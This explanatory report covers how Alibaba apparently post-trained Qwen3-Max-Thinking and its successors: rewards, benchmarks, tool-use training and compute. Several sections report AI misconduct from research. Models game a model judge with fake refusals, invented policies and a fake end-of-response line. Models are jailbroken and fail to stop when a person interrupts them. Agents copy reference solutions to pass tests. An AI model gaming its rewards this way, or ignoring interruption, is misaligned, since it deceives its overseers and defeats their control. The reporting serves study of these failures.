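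The second kind of reward uses a model to compare the answer with a reference. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". An exact-match rule would reject "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley, in 1818", but a model can mark it correct. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used the same judge to train models on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.4 percent before training, 25.1 percent after training with an exact-match rule, and 34.1 percent after training with the judge. The judge's verdicts on 200 answers matched people's 92 percent of the time, and every disagreement was over an answer that people accepted and the judge rejected. Agreement was higher after training than before, which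 suggests the models had not learned to exploit the judge's errors. But these answers were short, and longer ones give a model more ways to earn reward without settling on the correct answer, for example by naming several candidates so that the judge may credit the right one.

Open-ended requests, such as for advice on a difficult conversation with a colleague, have no reference answer. The Qwen team scored responses to these with a reward model trained on data about which answers people preferred. If people tended to choose longer or more confident answers, the reward model would learn to favor them, and the model being trained would learn to produce them, whether or not they were more useful.

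In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard for judging answers and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. The largest of these judges agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, scoring 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The researchers then trained three small models to earn high scores from the judges. Most of the small models eventually got full marks from their own judge, while gpt-oss-120b rated their answers worse and worse. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and giving a judge written criteria for each request did not prevent it.

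A judge that is accurate on the answers it was trained on can therefore still provide a poor reward, because reinforcement learning pushes the model toward unfamiliar answers that the judge scores too highly.

### What general training gained and cost

The Qwen team tested Qwen3-32B, a dense model, after each of the last three stages. These are its scores in thinking mode:

| Benchmark | What it tests | After reasoning RL | After merging the modes | After general RL |
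|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Arena-Hard | Answers a model judge prefers | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA* | Spotting false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF | The same over several turns and languages | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| LengthCtrl* | Writing to a set length | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
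| BFCL v3 | Calling software functions | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| ToolUse* | Using tools over several steps | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | Academic knowledge | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming problems | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

\* The Qwen team's own unpublished test.

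General reinforcement learning helped most with tool use, where the model gained 15.1 points on an in-house test but only 1.9 on BFCL v3, a public test of a similar skill. The model also became clearly better at following instructions and switched more reliably between thinking and non-thinking modes. Its score on a test of mode switching rose from 88.7 to 98.9.

But performance in mathematics and programming fell. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized ability to solve hard problems, and says it accepted this trade-off to make the model more versatile.

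Most of the loss in mathematics came from the fine-tuning that merged the two modes, rather than from general reinforcement learning. The merging accounted for 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME. The LiveCodeBench loss was split more evenly, with 1.2 points lost in the merging and 1.5 in general reinforcement learning. The AIME loss is also small. The test has 30 problems and the team averaged 64 attempts at each, so 2.4 points amount to less than one problem. In non-thinking mode, the AIME score rose during general reinforcement learning, from 28.5 to 31.0.

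This is the best published evidence on what general training does to a Qwen model, but it comes from one run of a model with about a thirtieth of Qwen3-Max's parameters. With more computation for reinforcement learning, Alibaba may have recovered the lost points, or it may have accepted a similar trade-off.

### Factual knowledge

Alibaba's January announcement gives these scores for knowledge, instruction following and preferences:

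| Benchmark | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 92.8 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 85.0 |
| C-Eval | 93.7 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| IFBench | 70.9 | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| MultiChallenge | 63.3 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 47.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 90.2 | 80.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 | 66.5 |

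Knowledge was the weakest of the three areas. Qwen3-Max-Thinking came last on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and second to last on the harder MMLU-Pro. It came first on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, but led Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points.

Alibaba lists factual knowledge among the areas that improved, but Qwen3-235B-A22B had already scored 92.7 on MMLU-Redux in May 2025. If the test conditions were similar, Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained a tenth of a point, though it is more than four times as large. Rivals scored higher, so there was still room for improvement. The gain on C-Eval was larger, from 89.6 to 93.7.

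These tests are multiple-choice, so a model can recognize the right answer or eliminate the wrong ones. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, has no answer choices. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model loses no points by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3-Max-Thinking a score of −34, behind the Chinese models MiniMax-M2.1 (−30), DeepSeek V3.2 (−23) and Kimi K2.5 (−11), and behind Gemini 3 Pro (16).

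A score of −34 means that the model gave 34 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions. Right and wrong answers together cannot exceed 100, so it answered at most 33 percent correctly.

Reinforcement learning can help a model answer more factual questions correctly, but probably not by teaching it many new facts. Yang and colleagues trained models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in the training questions. Scores still rose by an average of about 27 percent relative to their starting values. Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 31.4 to 43.6 percent on Natural Questions. The models could not have learned the tested facts from the training questions, so they must have become better at recalling what they had learned in pretraining.

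To find out how, the researchers had the original models answer each question many times. After training, one or two attempts found the correct answer about as often as 16 or 32 had before. With 256 attempts, the gap nearly closed because the original models could usually find the answer eventually. The Qwen team had seen something similar in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 67.6, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90 percent.

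The most useful training questions were the ones that a model had failed 128 times in a row. They made up about 18 percent of the data, but training on them alone gave 83 percent of the improvement from training on all of it. A model can fail this many times on a question it sometimes answers correctly. If it is right once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53 percent chance of failing all 128. During training it may produce the correct answer, and the update then makes that answer more likely.

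If the model never produces the right answer, there is nothing to reward. This probably explains why training barely changed scores on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions on which the models started at around 4 or 5 percent. After reinforcement learning, two of the three models scored slightly lower and one slightly higher. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes, from tests on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, that the training helps a model retrieve facts it already has.

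Reasoning before answering also helps recall. In non-thinking mode, the finished Qwen3-32B scored 85.7 on MMLU-Redux, 5.2 points lower than in thinking mode. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models recalled facts 6.9 percent worse on average when they had to answer without reasoning. Asking them to think step by step improved recall slightly even though they were already reasoning, which suggests that training on mathematics and code had not taught them the best way to reason when recalling facts.

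Admitting ignorance is a separate skill, and a reward for correct answers alone discourages it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and declining earns nothing, so the model learns to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point and declining still earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Guessing then scores better than declining only when p is above one-half.

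Alibaba has not said how it scored "I don't know" answers when it trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the Qwen3 report, post-training raised Qwen3-32B's score for spotting false premises from 50.4 to 68.1. But most of that gain came from the fine-tuning that merged the two modes, and rejecting a false premise is easier than recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge.

The later Qwen3.7-Max scored 14 on AA-Omniscience, 48 points above Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and may have gained most of those points by declining to answer more often. Its hallucination rate was 23 percent, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines this rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one. These figures imply that Qwen3.7-Max answered about 30 percent of questions correctly and 16 percent incorrectly, and declined the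 other 54 percent. Qwen3-Max-Thinking could also have answered 30 percent correctly and still scored −34.

Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, answered 56 percent of the questions correctly, but its score of 16 implies that it got about 40 percent wrong and rarely declined to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that larger models tend to contain more factual knowledge but are not always more reliable. A trillion parameters could help Qwen3-Max store facts, but Alibaba would still have to train it to recognize when it lacks them.

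### Instruction following

The evidence of improvement is much stronger for instruction following. IFBench tests whether a model meets precise conditions in a request, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 70.9, second to GPT-5.2-Thinking among the five models. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and earlier details over a long conversation, it scored 63.3, just below Gemini 3 Pro's 64.2.

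Artificial Analysis measured Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 71 percent on IFBench, in line with Alibaba's own figure and up from 54 percent for the November preview. The preview was an unfinished version of the same model, so the 17-point gain probably came from training between November and January rather than from more parameters. This fits the results for Qwen3-32B, whose IFEval score rose by 12 points between the end of reasoning training and the end of general reinforcement learning.

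It is harder to say which part of the training was responsible. The finished model wrote almost three times as many tokens as the preview in Artificial Analysis's tests, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to check its answer against the request. Rewards for following instructions and for solving hard problems could both have contributed.

IFEval also closely resembles the training, because it tests conditions that a program can check, as many rule-based rewards do. A high score on such a test is good evidence that the model can count words and keep to formats, but weaker evidence that it understands what a user wants. MultiChallenge is closer to an ordinary conversation, so the strong result there is reassuring.

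### Preferences and model judges

Alibaba also claims better "alignment with human preferences", by which it means only that people like the answers. In AI safety research, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers intended, including when nobody is monitoring it.

Alibaba's evidence is Arena-Hard v2, on which Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 90.2 and the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 81.7. In this test, another model, rather than a person, compares each answer with one from an older model and picks the better one. The default judge is GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5.

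Liu and colleagues tested how far a model can get by fooling such a judge. Besides judges that score at once, they trained judges that reason first. Small models trained with the reasoning judges earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b by tricking it. A version of Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. It wrote that a policy forbade the task, made up the policy's text, inserted a fake end-of-response line, and then added praise for the refusal. The researchers found this strategy in all 100 answers they inspected. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not help.

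The same model scored 89.6 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, although it had never trained with that test's judge. It scored only 39.1 on the part with difficult prompts. Another version of Llama, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 and 86.2 respectively. This version made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 often treated them as the user's and marked the other answer down.

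Nothing suggests that Qwen3-Max-Thinking uses a trick this crude, and it also scores well on tests with known answers, where the trick would not help. But a model can learn to match a judge's preferences in subtler ways, such as through layout, length or a confident tone. The Qwen team used model-based rewards for the earlier Qwen3 models, and Alibaba says it used model-based feedback for this one too. If the judges in training and testing have similar preferences, part of the model's lead on Arena-Hard may come from matching them.

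The earlier Qwen3 models give some reason for suspicion. In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 96.1 on the original Arena-Hard, more than ten points ahead of four other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On IFEval, which is scored by fixed rules, it came last of the five with 83.2. It may have written answers that were more appealing but followed the instructions less carefully, which a preference reward would encourage.

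Arena-Hard v2 also ranks some models oddly. In Liu and colleagues' table, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 scored 92.4 on creative writing and 86.8 on difficult prompts, while Alibaba reports 80.6 overall for the much newer GPT-5.2-Thinking. The two tests may have used different settings, but if they didn't, the benchmark is a poor measure of general progress. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score shows that a model judge rated its answers very highly, but blind votes by people would be better evidence that users like them.

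### Safety tests

None of the 19 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement tests safety, and the company does not appear to have published a safety evaluation of the model. The Qwen3 report does not list avoiding harm among the abilities that general reinforcement learning was meant to improve, though the team labeled its pretraining text for safety.

The most detailed outside test comes from Tong and colleagues, a team led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. They sent 18 models harmful requests in six categories, including privacy violations, crime and sexual content. They then repeated the test with five jailbreak methods, which disguise or reword a request to get around a model's training. The figures are the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer:

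| Model | Direct requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.33 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.67 | 8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33 | 9.60 |
| Qwen3-Max (January snapshot) | 0.33 | 11.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33 | 33.07 |

The percentages imply about 300 direct requests, of which Qwen3-Max answered one, a privacy request. Jailbreaks made it about 33 times as likely to give a harmful answer, and only four of the 18 models did worse. The model had evidently learned to refuse requests that look harmful, but it often answered them when they were reworded. It was slightly easier to jailbreak than the smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, so the extra size and training had not made it more robust.

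Tong and colleagues also tested whether models stop when a person interrupts a long task. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2 percent of the time. The table lists Qwen3-Max's failure rate as 0.11 percent. This may be a typo for 11 percent, because Kimi K2.5's rate is similarly small and every other model's is a whole number.

The results are listed under the snapshot's API name, which covers both thinking and non-thinking modes. The mode used could affect the results. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that jailbreaks worked more often on models in thinking mode, in tests that included small Qwen3 models. Some models' reasoning described a harmful answer as educational, and other models answered even though their reasoning had identified the harm. Yet *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a related reasoning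 model, among the three safest of 32, so reasoning does not necessarily make a model less safe.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking has a more favorable result on a test of safety in longer conversations. Wizwand's *Safety Dialogue Evaluation on SafeDialBench*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists it at 61.33 in March 2026, the highest of five Chinese models. Kimi K2.5, which resisted Tong and colleagues' jailbreaks far better, scored only 49.86. Wizwand is a secondhand source, but both results could be accurate because the two tests measure different things.

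Outside reviewers rate Alibaba's safety practices poorly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has experts grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in December 2025, the lowest grade of eight developers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it another D− in July, with an F for risk assessment and a C− for current harms, but ranked it above three of the nine companies covered.

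## Training the model to use tools

An agent is a language model that works through a task using tools such as a search engine, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Tool use is the only part of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's training that Alibaba describes.

### How a tool call works

A language model can only write text, so a program around it, called a harness, carries out its actions. The harness first gives the model a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a 30-year mortgage of $250,000 at the current interest rate:

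1. The model writes a search request in a format that the harness recognizes.
2. The harness pauses the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text.
3. The model finds a rate of 6 percent in the results and writes a short program to calculate the payment.
4. The harness runs the program and adds its output, 1,498.88, to the text.
5. The model writes its answer to the user.

According to TestingCatalog, Qwen3-Max-Thinking can call tools while it reasons, so a search result can change how it approaches the rest of the problem.

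The model has three built-in tools: Search, Memory and Code Interpreter. According to the cloud company Vercel, Memory keeps track of a user's preferences and earlier context. Code Interpreter runs programs that the model writes. TestingCatalog's list of API tools includes one that extracts text from webpages but omits Memory, which may be available only in Alibaba's chat app.

Alibaba Cloud says that users previously had to select tools before each task, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking chooses them itself during a conversation. It also says that Search and Memory reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible because the model could answer at most a third of the questions on AA-Omniscience, so looking things up could help it a lot.

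Code Interpreter helps most with long calculations, where a model working in prose can easily make mistakes. In September 2025, Alibaba Cloud reported perfect scores on two mathematics contests for an unfinished version of the model that used a code interpreter and made several attempts in parallel.

### Learning when to use a tool

Alibaba first fine-tuned the model for tool use, then trained it further on diverse tasks with rule-based and model-based feedback. The second phase was almost certainly reinforcement learning, though Alibaba does not call it that. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning for the same purpose on the earlier Qwen3 models.

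Fine-tuning can teach a model the format of a tool call and show it typical situations in which a tool is useful. It is less good at teaching the model when it needs help, because the examples usually come from people or other models, whose knowledge has different gaps. Imitating them could lead the model to search for facts it already knows and guess at ones it doesn't.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own successes and failures. Suppose it attempts a question about a recent event sixteen times, getting six of eight attempts right when it searches and one of eight right when it answers from memory. Under GRPO, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.13 and each wrong one −0.88. The advantages add up to about 5 for the attempts with a search and about −5 for the others, so the update makes searching more likely on similar questions. On a question that the model always answers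 correctly from memory, searching doesn't increase the reward. It reduces the reward only if the developers penalize unnecessary calls, and Alibaba has not said whether it did.

For the Qwen3 models, the team ran each rollout as a complete exchange over many turns, in which the tools actually ran and returned their results to the model. It takes fewer resources to give the model a conversation up to one point and compare its next tool call with a reference call, but this method penalizes different calls that would have worked equally well, and the model never receives the results of its mistakes. In a full exchange, if the model writes a program that fails, it receives the error message and must fix the fault to earn the reward.

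Such a rollout mixes the model's own text with the tools' output. Developers normally exclude the tools' output from the training update, since the model did not write it and should not learn to produce search results itself.

This kind of practice was part of the general reinforcement learning that sharply raised Qwen3-32B's score on the team's in-house tool test. That test measures whether the model recognizes what the user wants, formats its calls correctly and fills in the right inputs. A fixed rule can reward these skills directly, but finishing a long piece of work is harder to teach.

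### Why long tasks are difficult to train on

Small errors add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 50-step task only 36 percent of the time. Every search result and file the model opens also adds to the text it has to process, and Qwen3-Max can process about 262,000 tokens at once. When Alibaba's engineers test search agents, they therefore often have the harness delete older tool results once the results reach a set total length, though the model may still need something in them.

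The model often learns nothing from failed attempts, because GRPO makes no change when every attempt in a group fails. If the model completes a task once in 100 attempts on average, a group of sixteen attempts has an 85 percent chance of containing no successes. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can sometimes complete, and they have to replace them with harder ones as it improves.

Even when a long attempt succeeds, the reward does not show which steps were responsible. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model makes 50 calls to repair a program and the attempt fails because one of them deletes an important file, the update makes all 50 less likely, including the 49 sensible ones. Likewise, pointless steps in a successful run become more likely. These errors tend to cancel over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in successful runs,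 but each attempt takes a lot of computation.

Much of that expense comes from waiting. A math answer needs only the model and a quick check, whereas a programming agent may have to install software and run a test suite several times. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the environment (the files, programs and websites the agent works with) so that attempts do not affect one another. If most attempts in a batch take five minutes and one takes forty, the chips assigned to generation are mostly idle for the last thirty-five minutes.

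### Scores on agent benchmarks

Alibaba compared Qwen3-Max-Thinking with GPT-5.2-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on these tests in January:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score | Rank of five | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software projects | 75.3 | 4 | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9 |
| Tau2-Bench | Help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company | 82.1 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5, 85.7 |
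| BFCL-V4 | Call software functions correctly, including for search and memory | 67.7 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5, 77.5 |
| Vita Bench | Handle food delivery, restaurant and travel requests | 40.9 | 4 | Claude Opus 4.5, 56.3 |
| Deep Planning | Plan trips and purchases within budgets and other limits | 28.7 | 3 | GPT-5.2-Thinking, 44.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level questions in many subjects | 49.8 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 45.8 |
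| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | The same | 30.2 | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 37.5 |

The model's best result was on Humanity's Last Exam, where tools raised its score by 19.6 points, compared with 15.7 for DeepSeek V3.2, 12.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, 10.0 for GPT-5.2-Thinking and 8.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-Max-Thinking evidently learned when and how to look things up, as Alibaba says it trained the model to do. But the exam's questions are public, so any score with web access also depends on how well the testers block pages that contain the answers.

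The model did less well on tests that require many dependent actions. It trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 15.4 points on Vita Bench and GPT-5.2-Thinking by 15.9 on Deep Planning. It had placed third on Tau2-Bench, but GPT-5.2 overtook it in February, when Alibaba Cloud reported new results after applying Anthropic's proposed corrections to the airline tasks. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score rose to 84.6, while GPT-5.2's rose from 80.9 to 87.1.

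Alibaba's February tables also included several agent tests that had been missing in January, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did poorly on most of them. On Terminal-Bench 2, where a model completes technical tasks by typing commands, it scored 22.5, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored between 54 and 60. On Tool Decathlon, which involves work across many everyday applications, it scored 18.8 and those three scored between 36 and 44. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, it scored 53.9, Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.2 and the other two scored higher still. The model was therefore much better at using a tool to answer a question than at carrying out a long job, and the January table made it look like a better agent than it was.

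### Comparison with the non-thinking model

Qwen3-Max-Instruct, the non-thinking version from September 2025, scored 69.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 74.8 on Tau2-Bench. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 5.7 and 7.3 points higher on them. Differences between the two models other than four months of reinforcement learning could account for much of these gains.

The newer model reasons before it acts, which can improve results even when the parameters stay the same. In the Qwen team's tests of Qwen3-32B, turning on the thinking mode raised the score on BFCL v3, an earlier version of the function-calling test, from 63.0 to 70.3, but lowered the score on the in-house tool test from 86.5 to 85.5. Qwen3-32B had already been through reinforcement learning in both modes, so these figures measure the effect of reasoning during use, but not how much the earlier reinforcement learning contributed to that reasoning.

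Alibaba also made changes besides the reinforcement learning between September and January. Vercel attributes the January snapshot's better overall performance to merging the thinking and non-thinking modes, which the team did by fine-tuning in the earlier Qwen3 models. Qwen3-Max-Instruct may also have been trained with reinforcement learning. Alibaba hasn't described that model's training, but the earlier Qwen3 models received reinforcement learning for their non-thinking mode too.

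Scores also depend on the harness and the test itself. Correcting the airline tasks in Tau2-Bench moved Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score by 2.5 points, a third of its apparent gain over the Instruct version, with no change to the model. The later Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 on BrowseComp when the harness removed older tool results gradually and 78.6 when it used a different method of clearing them. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Alibaba would have to test the model before and after that stage with the same harness and reasoning setting, and it has published no such test.

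### Qwen3.5: more environments and less waiting

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February 2026, according to Qwen's release list, three weeks after Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It attributed the post-training gains over the Qwen3 series mainly to greatly expanding the tasks and environments used for reinforcement learning. The team says it focused on making environments harder and more general, and avoided tuning the model for particular benchmarks.

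Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a useful comparison because Alibaba says the two base models perform about equally well, although Qwen3.5 is less than half the size.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 22.5 | 52.5 |
| Tool Decathlon | 18.8 | 38.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from the web) | 57.9 | 74.0 |
| MCP-Mark (working in online services and databases) | 33.5 | 46.1 |
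| Vita Bench | 40.9 | 49.7 |
| Deep Planning | 28.7 | 34.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 76.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 85.9 | 83.6 |

Qwen3.5's largest gains over Qwen3-Max-Thinking were on long tasks with many tools, while its scores on hard questions and self-contained programming problems were slightly lower. One would expect this pattern if Alibaba had added agent environments to a model of similar general ability. The comparison isn't controlled, because Qwen3.5 also has a different architecture and different pretraining text, but it is good evidence that Qwen3-Max-Thinking's weakness on long tasks came from its training rather than a lack of parameters.

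Running so many environments required a different training system. In the simplest arrangement, the model finishes a batch of attempts, the program updates the parameters, and the next batch begins. Alibaba's newer system is asynchronous. According to the technology news site The Decoder, one group of chips generates attempts, and another updates the parameters and sends them to the first. The generating chips can start new attempts while a few slow ones finish, and the training chips can work on those already complete.

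The drawback is greater staleness, which Alibaba says it has limited. Alibaba also uses Rollout Routing Replay and 8-bit numbers throughout to keep generation and training consistent. Together with other optimizations, the system made reinforcement learning three to five times as fast. Qwen3.5 followed so soon that some of this system probably existed while Alibaba was still training Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but the company has not said whether it used the system for that model.

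### Qwen3.7-Max: separating the task from the harness

A model trained in only one harness can learn habits that fail in another, such as relying on a particular file-editing command or the exact wording of an error message. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the May 2026 announcement of Qwen3.7-Max, describes a way to prevent this. The team builds each training exercise from a task, a harness and a verifier that checks the result, and combines these parts freely. With 1,000 tasks, five harnesses and two suitable verifiers for each task, it would have 10,000 different exercises. The Decoder reports that the team first used this approach with Qwen3.5.

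Alibaba tested Qwen3.7-Max in three harnesses on two of its own benchmarks. Scores ranged from 64.3 to 70.7 on QwenClawBench and from 66.0 to 68.3 on CoWorkBench, and they varied less than those of the earlier Qwen3.6-Plus. The 6.4-point gap on QwenClawBench means the choice of harness still mattered. Alibaba did not publish results for a version trained in a single harness, so it is uncertain how much of the consistency came from training in a mix of harnesses.

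The announcement also shows how agents can exploit a verifier. In reinforcement learning on software tasks, models tried to get around restrictions and find the reference solutions on GitHub, where many projects store their code. A run that copies the solution passes every test, so an undetected case teaches the model to cheat. Alibaba had Qwen3.7-Max review the records of these runs, and over more than 80 hours it added 13 detection rules and flagged 1,618 cases. Alibaba calls the flags accurate but does not say how many runs the model reviewed or how many cases it missed. A model may also overlook the kinds of cheating it is inclined to do itself.

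Alibaba also lengthened the training tasks, using simulated survival games to have the model practice planning over more than a thousand steps. In one demonstration, Qwen3.7-Max spent about 35 hours improving a piece of code for an unfamiliar chip, made 1,158 tool calls and ended with a version ten times as fast as the original. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* points out that this was an internal test. Alibaba also ran other models on the same task, and some stopped early after five rounds without a tool call.

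### Qwen3.8-Max: longer tasks and larger workspaces

Alibaba expanded the training for Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, tasks grew from single assignments to work lasting several days, workspaces grew from one file to nested folders, and the harnesses varied in their tools, versions and installed skills. A single reward system graded the results by running code, judging text and images against written criteria, and sending other agents to inspect the work. The team also balanced the tasks, difficulty levels and harnesses within each batch to keep training stable.

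According to The Decoder's 2026 report on the launch, the model's average on an internal index of more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725 during this training. The average peaked at around 4,000 environments and then dipped slightly. Alibaba's chart shows computation increasing with the number of environments, so some of the gain may have come from training for longer. The dip could be noise, or a sign that the later environments added little new.

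Alibaba had earlier used a much larger figure than 4,000. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5 mentions reinforcement learning across "million-agent environments", and the announcement says the training system can accommodate environments on that scale. These phrases may refer to individual copies or to capacity, while 4,000 is probably the number of distinct environments. The number of distinct environments is likely to matter more for teaching a model to handle unfamiliar work.

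Alibaba continued in this direction with Qwen4-Max in November. It says it optimized the model for real tasks in many fields and for using professional tools over long periods, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. In January, Alibaba had presented tool use mainly as a way to improve conversations. The change in emphasis suggests that the team came to believe its agents had mainly lacked varied, realistic and lengthy practice.

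## Estimating the computation spent on pretraining and reinforcement learning

Alibaba has not published how much computation it used to train Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The model's size and the amount of training text give a range for pretraining in which the highest estimate is a little over twice the lowest. Much less information is available about reinforcement learning, but one can calculate how much computation different amounts of it would have required and compare the results with runs that developers have described.

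### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers measure training computation in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

Two of the six come from the forward pass, in which the model reads a token and predicts the next one. The program multiplies an input number by each active parameter and adds the result to a running total. The other four come from the backward pass, in which the program traces the prediction error back through the layers. It makes two calculations for each parameter:

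- how the error depends on the input number, which it needs for correcting the earlier layers
- how the error depends on the parameter itself, which determines how to change it

Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition. The program changes the parameters only once per batch of text, which adds almost nothing per token. The total is therefore:

pretraining computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

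The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers, each with 64 attention heads that make these comparisons. If each head uses 128 numbers per token, a common size, comparing a token with one earlier token takes about 3 million FLOP across all heads and layers. In a passage of 4,096 tokens, the average token has about 2,048 others before it, so attention adds about 6 billion FLOP to a forward pass of 44 billion. This 14 percent error is small compared with the uncertainty about Qwen3-Max's active parameters.

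### The pretraining total

Two related models suggest how many active parameters Qwen3-Max might have. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 9.4 percent of its parameters for each token. The later Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion out of 2.4 trillion, or 4 percent, according to NVIDIA. If Qwen3-Max has exactly one trillion parameters, the higher share gives 94 billion active parameters and a total of:

6 × 94 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

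The lower share gives 40 billion active parameters and 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because Alibaba says the model has over a trillion parameters, both totals could be somewhat higher.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computation used to train AI models, estimates that training Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the estimate speculative. By the rule above, that implies about 69 billion active parameters. As another rough check, Alibaba's later speed comparisons imply that Qwen3-235B-A22B generates text about 2.5 times as fast as Qwen3-Max. If speed depended only on active parameters, Qwen3-Max would have about 55 billion.

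| Basis of the estimate | Active parameters | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Same active share as Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 69 billion (implied) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Speed relative to Qwen3-235B-A22B | 55 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Same active share as Qwen3.8-Max | 40 billion | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| For comparison: Qwen3-235B-A22B itself | 22 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

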